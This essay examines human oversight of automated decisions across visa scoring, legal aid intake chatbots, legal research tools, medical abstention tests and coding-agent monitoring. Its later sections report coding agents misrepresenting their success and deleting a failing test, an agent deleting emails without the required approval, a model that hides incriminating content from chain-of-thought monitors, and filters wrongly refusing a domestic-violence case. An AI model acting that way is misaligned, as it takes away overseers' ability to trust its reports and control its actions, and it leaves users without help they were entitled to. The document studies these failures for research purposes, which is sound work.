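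In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a low score to someone whose loan application a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. Under that reading, only the lender would have had to disclose information about the decision, and it had little to disclose because the agency held the information.

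The same reasoning might apply to a red rating on a visa application, if officials nearly always followed it. A high refusal rate among red cases would not be enough to show that they did, because an accurate rating system would also produce one. The best evidence would be similar applications that received different colours and different outcomes. The ruling came too late to bind British courts, but the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now makes "meaningful human involvement" an explicit test.

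Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as visas, asylum and courts. Evidence from bail courts suggests that the power to override a system helps only when officials use it well, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether they do.

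### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan considers rules that require human oversight harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely know the difference. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint by pointing to the official who made the final decision, and that official takes the blame for a system that other people chose and designed.

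Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) defends its visa software largely by repeating in public statements that officers make every refusal. That is true, but the software's sorting of applications could still affect how officers decide.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. An official can also explain a decision, treat an applicant with respect or take legal responsibility, and may do these things well despite being poor at catching mistakes. They argue that lawmakers should specify which of these jobs they want the person to do. This is sensible, but a visa officer with two minutes per application probably can't do any of them properly.

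Angelova and colleagues' results suggest another reply, that oversight is possible if one judge in ten improves on the algorithm. A court could learn what those judges do differently, or let only judges with a good record override the algorithm. Elected judges might dislike being ranked, and each would have to decide many cases before anyone could tell skill from luck.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval through a public process. Canada's impact assessments are a step in this direction, since they are public and a level 2 rating requires peer review, bias testing and a way for people to override the system. But they lack evidence that the oversight works. IRCC could supply some of this evidence by publishing the current agreement rate from its existing blind audit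 and extending the audit to a sample of refused applications, which a second officer would decide without seeing the first decision.

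## Legal aid intake and legal research tools: referring, asking and declining to answer

Legal aid organisations give free help with problems such as evictions to people who can't afford a lawyer, but they have money for only some of those who qualify. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) reports that applicants in the United States may wait on hold for hours before anyone considers their case. In a first check called intake, a staff member then looks at formal requirements, such as income and citizenship, and at whether the organisation takes that kind of problem. Deciding whether it takes the problem is hard to automate because the criteria are vague, such as how "severe" a broken heater is, and can change from week to week as grants end and staff leave. If the organisation turns someone away by mistake, there is often no record for a second person to review, whereas a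 refused visa application stays on file.

If intake staff wrongly accept someone, a lawyer soon catches the mistake when reviewing the case. But a tenant with a good defence who is wrongly refused just hangs up, and the organisation never learns of the error. Its records will therefore show plenty of wrong acceptances and hardly any wrong refusals, whatever the true numbers are.

### A screening tool for tenants in Missouri

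Steenhuis and Westermann built a tool with four legal aid programmes in Missouri that gives tenants an idea of their chances of qualifying for help before they wait in the phone queue. It takes about five minutes on a phone. Ordinary code checks location and the formal requirements. Tenants then describe their problem in their own words, and GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, compares the description with the programme's written intake rules. It returns "qualifies", "does not qualify" or a follow-up question, with a limit of ten questions.

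The tool can give a negative result but can't close a case. It phrases its results as recommendations, warns that the AI can be wrong, and gives the programme's phone number so that applicants can still complete a full intake.

To test the idea, Steenhuis and Westermann wrote 16 scenarios with ChatGPT's help and applied three programmes' rules to each, which gave 48 pairs. The right response was to accept in 18 pairs, deny in 25 and ask a question in 5. They ran eight models on every pair. The table shows four of the models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

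| Model | Right first response, out of 48 | Ineligible cases denied, out of 25 | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 39 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 | 7 | 0 |

Together, the eight models asked 83 needless questions and made 49 wrong acceptances but only 3 wrong denials. Steenhuis and Westermann conclude that even the worst models could be safe for screening. But six of the models avoided wrong denials largely by denying few cases, between 7 and 11 of the 25 they should have denied. The other two denied more cases and made all three wrong denials. This is the usual trade-off between coverage and error, and a programme that wanted a shorter phone queue would be tempted to use the models that deny more.

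The test is also small, so a model that made no wrong denials in the 23 pairs where denial was wrong could still have a true error rate of up to about 12%. Intake staff did not take the same test, so there is no human baseline. They might not have scored perfectly, since the researchers had misread one city's rule and discovered the mistake through GPT-4-turbo's answers.

The phone number protects applicants less than it seems to, because people use the tool to decide whether to join the queue. Suppose 1,000 eligible tenants use the tool and it wrongly discourages 20 of them, 15 of whom never call. If everyone else calls, staff who check every caller would find 5 mistakes among 985 people and estimate the error rate at 0.5% instead of the true 2%. A lawyer could look for the other mistakes by reading a random sample of the descriptions that led to a negative result, but would still miss people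 who left out the fact that made them eligible.

### Facts that applicants leave out

People can easily leave out such a fact. *LexPilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 students read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the other students included 68.1%, in messages of similar length. Real users may offer even less. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) used a language model to sort about 3,850 questions that members of the public had put to GPT-4. The model found no facts about the user's own case in 70% of them, but nobody checked its sorting.

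A system that lacks a fact should ask for it or decline to answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models silently assumed the missing details and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, tested how well FETCH asks follow-up questions. The Oregon State Bar uses this tool to match people with the right kind of lawyer. Steenhuis and Harvey wrote 200 deliberately tricky scenarios, each with an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the category. For example, someone writes that they hurt their knee but doesn't mention that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work. If FETCH asked a question that the hidden fact would answer, it received the fact and classified the case again.

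| Hidden fact concerns | Asked about it, out of 20 | Then chose the intended category |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk-driving charge or licence problem | 20 | 18 |
| Custody or child support | 17 | 17 |
| Injury at work or elsewhere | 19 | 5 |
| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 | 3 |
| Domestic violence | 2 | 2 |
| All ten topics (out of 200) | 138 | 90 |

FETCH asked about the deciding fact in 69% of scenarios but reached the intended category in only 45%. In Steenhuis and Harvey's more favorable account, a follow-up answer corrected a wrong category 18 times and made a right one wrong 4 times, and another 26 cases were "neutral" because the category did not change. But they had designed the hidden facts to change the category, so most of those 26 look like failures to use the answer. Some of these failures would do little harm, since a lawyer who handles workplace injuries may well handle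 other injuries too.

The domestic violence result is more serious. Someone who asks for advice on separating from a partner may not mention that the partner has cut off their access to money, and experts recommend asking about abuse in every family-law intake. A fixed set of screening questions would fix most of this problem without improving the model, and the tool would rely less on the model to determine when to ask.

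Safety filters can also cause wrongful refusals. In the Missouri tests, Google's Gemini blocked a scenario in which a survivor of domestic violence wrote that a landlord wouldn't renew the lease after calls to the police. In Oregon, Steenhuis and Harvey considered a filter for threatening messages but worried that it would screen out people reporting violence against them. Bar staff raised a separate concern that someone who wanted to remove their mother's ex-husband from her home might have no right to sue. Steenhuis and Harvey thought that automatically rejecting such a person might be unethical, and did not change the tool. Every screen of the live version, including the error screens, shows a phone number.

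### Running services and prototypes

Several organisations now run chatbots for the public, though most give information and don't decide who gets a lawyer. Legal Aid of North Carolina launched its assistant, LIA, in July 2024. LIA draws only on documents that staff have approved, and it answers "I don't know" when a question falls outside them. The organisation's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025) acknowledges that this may frustrate people who want more detailed guidance.

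The organisation does not report LIA's deferral rate, which is how often it gives that answer. The number of conversations is also uncertain. The overview reported just over 15,000 by June 2025, while Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) later announced more than 50,000 in the first year. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a conversation.

The Nevada courts run a chatbot for people handling family and probate cases without a lawyer. A class at Duke University audited 1,462 sessions and rated about 46% of the chatbot's answers "helpful and actionable" and 1% (about 15 sessions) harmful, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026). Even one harmful answer could matter a great deal in a custody case. The class recommended that the chatbot be improved at recognising dangerous situations and directing people to emergency services. The ratings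 don't cover what people did after they got their answers.

Lone Star Legal Aid (2026) in Texas operates three chatbots, one of them for the public, and lists "How do we know whether it works?" among its open questions. Students at Stanford Law School built a prototype intake agent for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino that interviews tenants, applies the intake criteria and writes a summary for staff. Stanford Law School (2026) reported that none of that year's student-built legal tools was ready for wide release by the summer.

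None of these organisations appears to have published what share of users its tool transfers to staff. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether users who are shown a phone number go on to speak to someone or whether, as with many of the eye clinics' referrals, nothing comes of it.

### Research tools that make fewer errors by answering less

Lawyers research the law with a different kind of tool, which searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model that writes an answer with citations. Vendors had advertised this method as a solution to invented cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products in spring 2024 on 202 questions registered in advance.

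An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Refusals, irrelevant replies and correct statements without a citation counted as incomplete. No vendor had planned a deferral rate, but the share of incomplete answers is a rough substitute, since those answers leave the lawyer to do the research. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

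| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | nearly half |
| Westlaw's tool, if it ignored half the questions at random | 21% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 44% |

Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong, although it hallucinated on about the same share of all questions as Lexis+ AI and a much smaller share than Westlaw's tool. If Westlaw's tool had left a random half of the questions unanswered, its results would have been almost the same as Ask Practical Law AI's, and its remaining answers would have been no more reliable. The error rate over all questions is coverage multiplied by selective risk, so a vendor can halve it by halving coverage.

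Refusing helps only when a tool refuses questions it would have got wrong. Ask Practical Law AI probably refused for another reason, since it searches only practice guides by the company's own lawyers and often had no document on the subject. Magesh and colleagues found that it and Westlaw's tool answered fewer questions than plain GPT-4 but weren't significantly more trustworthy when they did answer. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary, so it may refuse more often in ordinary use. Lexis+ AI answered the most questions of the three products and had the lowest error rate among its answers, which shows that caution isn't the only way to reduce errors.

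Answer length also affects these figures. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, twice as many as Ask Practical Law AI's. A long answer with one error may be more useful than a short answer with one, but it takes longer to check.

### Newer tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found far fewer refusals in July 2025. It put 200 questions from law firms to three legal products and ChatGPT. The products each failed to answer between 2 and 11 questions, partly for technical reasons. Accuracy was between 78% and 81%. The products scored 74% to 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI.

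The products from 2024 had not necessarily improved that much. Magesh and colleagues included questions designed to expose weaknesses, while the law firms supplied questions typical of their work. The two tests also covered different products. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis did not take part, and that a third company, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI allows such withdrawals, so the published scores are probably higher than they would be if participation were compulsory.

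ChatGPT sometimes replied that it couldn't find a judgment and then answered from memory, and such replies could receive partial credit. A lawyer can treat the answer as a lead to check, but someone without legal training might remember it and forget that the judgment wasn't found.

Tests from 2026 focus more on when a model should decline to answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out that in almost all legal datasets the right answer is among the options and every error counts the same, neither of which is true when a lawyer checks a citation. Under such scoring, guessing is never worse than declining. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested three newer research tools on LaborBench, a set of questions about each state's unemployment insurance rules. Earlier standard search-based systems had reached 70% on its yes-or-no questions. If half the right answers are "yes", a system could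 reach 70% by knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) separates useful refusals from harmful ones. When models had to answer questions about statutes from memory, those that declined more often, such as GPT-4o at 14.9%, made fewer errors. Declining was a failure when the models had all the relevant text, but it was the only right response when the text was insufficient. Qwen3-32B declined in 54.4% of the cases with insufficient text. A buyer could test a commercial product the same way, by asking some questions that its database can answer and some that it can't.

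### Who receives the unanswered question

A lawyer whose research tool declines to answer can search the database by hand. This takes some time, but the lawyer knows the question is still open. Lawyers can also check a doubtful answer, though they don't always do so. Vals AI counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which practitioners had filed documents containing invented citations or faulty legal analysis from AI.

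A tenant whose chatbot answers "I don't know" may have nobody else to ask, and may conclude that the law offers no help. Under Chow's rule, with the penalties used earlier of 100 for a wrong answer and 20 for a refusal, the lawyer's tool should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. If the penalty for a wrong answer is the same for the tenant but the penalty for a refusal is 60, because the deadline to respond to an eviction passes, the tool should answer once it is 40% sure. This result is uncomfortable because the tenant is also the person least able to notice a wrong answer.

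Raising the threshold alone would give this tenant fewer wrong answers but more refusals, so it would not help. A staffed phone line would help, and if it reduced the harm of a refusal to 5, the tool should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. A cautious chatbot therefore suits a legal aid organisation only if the organisation has people to take the questions the chatbot declines, but organisations usually want a chatbot because they are short of such people.

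There is no good evidence yet on how any of this affects people's cases. The studies of intake tools tested written scenarios, and the Nevada audit rated answers. None of them followed applicants to see whether more eligible people got a lawyer or kept their homes. The Missouri programmes could start by playing their on-hold message, which tells callers about the screening tool, to a random half of callers. If staff then completed intake for fewer eligible people in that half than in the other, the tool would be discouraging people who qualify. This comparison would detect only a fairly large loss, but it would count people who hang up and never call again.

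## Oversight of general-purpose models: which conditions for safe deferral still hold

Penda's clinics and Missouri's legal aid programmes each gave a general-purpose language model one narrow job. Chatbots built on such models take questions on any subject, and agents also take actions. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads a programmer's files, runs commands and rewrites software, and it may stop for approval. To keep agents safe, companies often rely on a form of deferral in which the agent, or a second program that monitors it, allows routine actions and refers doubtful ones to a person.

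Six conditions made deferral workable in hospitals and law firms, to the extent that it did work.

| Condition | Breast screening | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The question is fixed | Does this exam show signs of cancer? | Is this action safe, and did the user want it? |
| Someone learns the outcome later | From a biopsy or a later cancer | Sometimes, from a failed test or a complaint |
| A score keeps its meaning | Until a new scanner or software update | Until the next model, often within months |
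| Most cases are easy | More than 99% of women have no cancer | Most commands are routine |
| A person does better on the deferred cases | Often, with the help of earlier images | Depends on what the person has to judge |
| Someone can check the accepted cases | Slowly, by following women for years | Logs can record every action, but harm is rare |

The condition that holds up best for general-purpose models is that many cases are easy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its models, reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. But agents take so many actions that small risks add up. If each action had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing serious harm, a session of 1,000 actions would have about a 1% chance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem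 in a model built for long tasks, which had more opportunities to do something unwanted because it was persistent. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught, and the company paused access.

### Exam questions with no right answer

The simplest way to make a chatbot defer is to let it decline when it is unsure. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Its benchmark, MedQAbstain, takes multiple-choice medical questions, removes the right answer and adds the option "I abstain", presented as a safety-critical choice with clinical consequences. Every other option is wrong, but the models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question so the models could only guess.

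Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made questions uncertain less drastically. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete the most informative clue from each of about 2,000 questions from medical licensing exams and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They then added an option to abstain and tested about 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. Larger models abstained no more reliably than smaller ones, and worked examples or instructions to reason step by step made little difference. Turning on the Qwen models' "thinking mode" made them abstain slightly less.

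Human reviewers also judged a small sample of the questions with a missing clue, answered by Qwen models.

| | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers thought a clinician would abstain | 5 | 33 |
| Reviewers thought a clinician could answer | 2 | 9 |

The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where it should have. Five of its seven abstentions were justified, slightly below the rate expected from abstaining at random, because abstaining was right in 38 of the 49 cases. In this small sample, the model's abstentions did not help identify which questions lacked essential information, although Machcha and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that five of the seven were justified.

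The instructions may explain part of this result. The prompt stated that exactly one option was correct and asked models to make their "best effort" to select it. This encourages guessing, and a doctor given the same instructions might guess too.

The models' internal probabilities were more informative than their choices. Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, which converts those probabilities into a set of plausible answers. They calibrated it on 30% of the questions so that the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The set has one answer when the model gives that answer a much higher probability than the others, and four when the probabilities are close together. Accuracy was generally lower when the set was larger, so a designer could defer whenever the set is large instead of relying on the model to abstain. This only works if the company running the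 model discloses the probabilities. OpenAI does not disclose them for its reasoning models, so the researchers had to leave those models out of the analysis.

### Stated confidence on brain scans

Chatbot users normally can't see the model's probabilities, but they can ask it to state its confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a threshold on that stated confidence could separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The study used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest from healthy volunteers. Each model labeled each slice as showing or not showing a tumor or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

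The table shows results for four of the models on the glioma patients' slices. Coverage is the largest share of slices that any threshold could accept without exceeding the error limit.

| Model | Sensitivity | Average confidence | Coverage, 5% error limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 92–94% | 0 | 24.4% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 95–96% | 0 | 0 | 57.8% |
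| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 80–81% | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight models had a threshold that met the 5% limit, even though the researchers searched for one using the correct answers. A clinic would have to choose its threshold in advance, so it would probably do worse.

Stated confidence mostly reflected which answer the model had given. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% when it reported a tumor and about 90% when it reported none, whether or not it was right. MedGemma-4B seems to have been more confident in its "no" answers, even though they were less reliable than its "yes" answers. A clinic that accepted every "yes" from MedGemma-4B, regardless of confidence, would have covered 35% of the slices within the 20% limit, while no confidence threshold would have covered any.

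The results also depended heavily on who was scanned. About 70% of the glioma patients' slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices had shown one, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong at the same confidence. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 96% of the healthy volunteers' slices, so a hospital that tested it only on healthy people would have approved it under the 5% limit without any deferral, yet it missed 58% of the abnormalities in patients. The London mammography trial had a similar problem when scanners changed, but a chatbot's users can change from minute to minute.

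The models were fairly small, and they saw one slice where a radiologist would have the whole scan. Some of the answers counted as errors may be debatable, because the reference labels came from outlines of tumor and treatment-related changes that might not be visible in the image shown. Restricting the test to large abnormalities and to clean slices far from any abnormality did not bring any of the four models in the table within the 5% limit.

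### Newer models on harder cases

RadLE 2.0, a test from Ashoka University in India, includes much stronger models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports how 16 models did on 200 radiology cases. Each model either gave a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero.

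Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost level with the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model recognises cases it should hand over. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly everything and were often wrong.

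The scoring asks for less caution than most clinics would want. In Chow's terms, a right answer costs −1, a wrong one 1 and a refusal 0, so the highest acceptable probability of error is

$$t = \frac{0-(-1)}{1-(-1)} = 0.5.$$

To do well on RadLE, a model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Under the weights used earlier for a misread character, it should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. So a model that has learned to do well on RadLE could still answer far too often for a hospital.

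Models are catching up with radiologists quickly, so fewer handoffs may be worthwhile. When the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) came out in September 2025, radiologists scored 83% and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. A hospital that sent the model's doubtful cases to a trainee might already have been making some of its diagnoses worse. To find out, researchers would need to report how accurate people are on the cases each model declines.

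### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and that over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%.

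A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Measuring attention requires planting a dangerous prompt and checking whether the reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an AI classifier that checks each action in place of the user. The table is calculated from the published totals.

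| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the AI check caught 89%. If a company used the AI check first and then asked a person about every command the check allowed, the number caught would rise only from 937 to 943. Learning to defer would send none of these commands to a person, because the AI check was much more likely to be right.

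Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The most obvious explanation is fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits when people interrupt it less. A check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones, and Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the AI check blocked in this experiment.

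People do better when they are looking for danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, but about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew that the point of the game was to find them. In ordinary work, a programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. Even in the game, 7% of players approved everything, and only 21% caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

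### Reviewers of agents' code

Programmers also review an agent's finished work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub in 2025. Across their 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell between January and June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

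Yu and colleagues think the reviewers probably became used to the agents' work and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept commenting as much as before, but those whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. The code may also have improved, since all four main agents received updates that year, and better code would produce the same pattern because reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. Counting the bugs found later in approved changes would help settle the question, because the number per change should rise if reviewers became careless and fall if the code improved.

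### Questions that only the user can answer

Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan lets users check whether the agent has understood what they want, which they can judge better than any classifier. The same users may have no idea what a long shell command does.

An AI check has the opposite weakness. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of an earlier version of auto mode in 128 scenarios that varied in how clearly the user had expressed the request, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the check let 115 through (81%). It also blocked 20% of the legitimate actions. Anthropic has changed the check since, but the gap between the 81% miss rate here and the 11% in its own experiment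 is probably due mainly to what the check had to judge. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asked for it, but deleting ten files may be exactly what the user wanted or a disaster, and the command looks the same in both cases.

A radiologist and a mammography program both look for cancer, so researchers can compare their answers and send each exam to whichever is better at reading it. Oversight of an agent has no such fixed question. A sensible division would have the AI check handle questions about danger and the user handle questions about intentions.

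However, users can also be steered on questions of judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The option the agent favored was chosen at random, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two equally reasonable options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. Following the agent may not have harmed the analysis, but the analysts made fewer of the decisions than they appeared to. An agent that needs to know what the user wants should therefore ask before it makes a recommendation. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's answers were more independent of it.

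### When the agent stops to ask

Many users eventually stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents' autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Cosmic. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, The Decoder reports.

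Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching for trouble. Part of the increase may come from how the study counts interruptions, because a new user can stop an action by refusing the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Neither rate shows whether people intervene at the right moments.

Human oversight is also less common on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks involved some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks carry more risk, Chow's rule would call for more oversight of them. One reason they get less may be that a person can't follow the hundreds of steps a complex task needs.

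On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. In the exams, by contrast, models almost never declined to answer. The exams offered only a fixed list of options, while an agent can ask for a missing fact and then continue. But the 16.4% deferral rate does not show whether the agent asks about the steps that matter. Researchers could check this by collecting sessions that ended badly and counting how often the agent had asked about the harmful step before taking it.

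An agent that asks about some steps could also make people less careful with the others. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed more treatments when the model withheld some of its scores. A programmer whose agent regularly asks for help might likewise assume that it is sure of everything it does without asking. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

An agent can also lose the instruction to ask during a long session. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting emails from her much larger real one, apparently because the instruction was lost when the software condensed the text to fit the model's working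 memory. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its long-running model, which retained instructions less reliably as sessions went on. According to IT Brief UK, the company changed the model's training and built a monitor that tracks the direction of a whole session and can pause it.

### Learning what happened afterwards

Some of an agent's mistakes surface quickly because a program crashes or a test fails. But users often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert. The deletion also removed a test that could have alerted the user to a problem by failing.

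Outcomes are harder to learn when a chatbot gives advice, since the person may follow it and never come back. OpenAI has tried using users' mood as a clue, and reports that conversations in which it worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. This helps reviewers decide where to look, but the signal is weak. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, reviewers would still have to read about 50 conversations in which the user's mood worsened to find one. The AI judges in that project also found problems that users did not seem to have noticed, and a search based on mood will miss many of those.

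### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and an automatic monitor flags 0.5% of them for human review. Reviewing the 5,000 flagged actions at three minutes each would take 250 hours, or a full working day for about 31 people.

Now suppose that 10 of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
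| Harmful | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 4,991 | 994,999 |

Only one flag in 556 is correct, compared with one safety-net alert in 11 in PRAIM. The monitor in this example is very accurate, wrongly flagging only one harmless action in 200. Its yield is far lower because cancer is roughly 600 times as common in a screening programme as harm is among these actions. To match PRAIM's yield, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 90 actions a day, or one in 11,000.

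Even with PRAIM's yield, radiologists rejected about half of the alerts. A reviewer who has dismissed 555 flags in a row will struggle to read the next one with an open mind. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch about one of the nine the monitor flagged. The whole system's sensitivity would then be about 12%, compared with 90% for the monitor alone.

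A second AI could review the flags first. If it forwarded 95% of the flagged actions that were harmful and 2% of those that were harmless, people would receive about 108 flags a day, and one in 13 would be for a harmful action. Reviewing them would take people between five and six hours a day instead of 250. OpenAI has built something similar for its own staff's use of agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. The layers are probes that read the monitored model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behavior, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

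Every extra layer can also miss a harmful action. If each of four layers forwarded 90% of the harmful actions that reached it, and their mistakes were independent, people would see only 66% of them. Like a rule-out system, the early layers therefore need very high sensitivity, even if they raise many false alarms, because later layers can't recover what they discard.

A monitor that relies on a model's step-by-step reasoning could also become less sensitive after the model is upgraded. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in that reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Staff might not notice that the monitor is missing more, because fewer flags would look like better behavior.

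### Checking the actions that nobody flagged

The company would also want to know how many harmful actions the monitor misses. By the rule of three, to show that fewer than one in a million unflagged actions is harmful, people would have to check about three million of them, chosen at random, and find no harm. That is more actions than the agents take in three days, and checking them at three minutes each would take 150,000 hours.

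The monitor in the example would very likely fail this test anyway. It misses one harmful action among about 995,000 unflagged ones, so a sample of three million would contain about three harmful ones on average, and the chance of finding none is about 5%.

AI reviewers could read all three million actions, but the result would depend on their sensitivity. If they shared the monitor's blind spots, they would report a clean sample even if it contained harmful actions. The company could have people re-check a few thousand of the AI reviewers' decisions at random, but these would probably not include any harmful actions.

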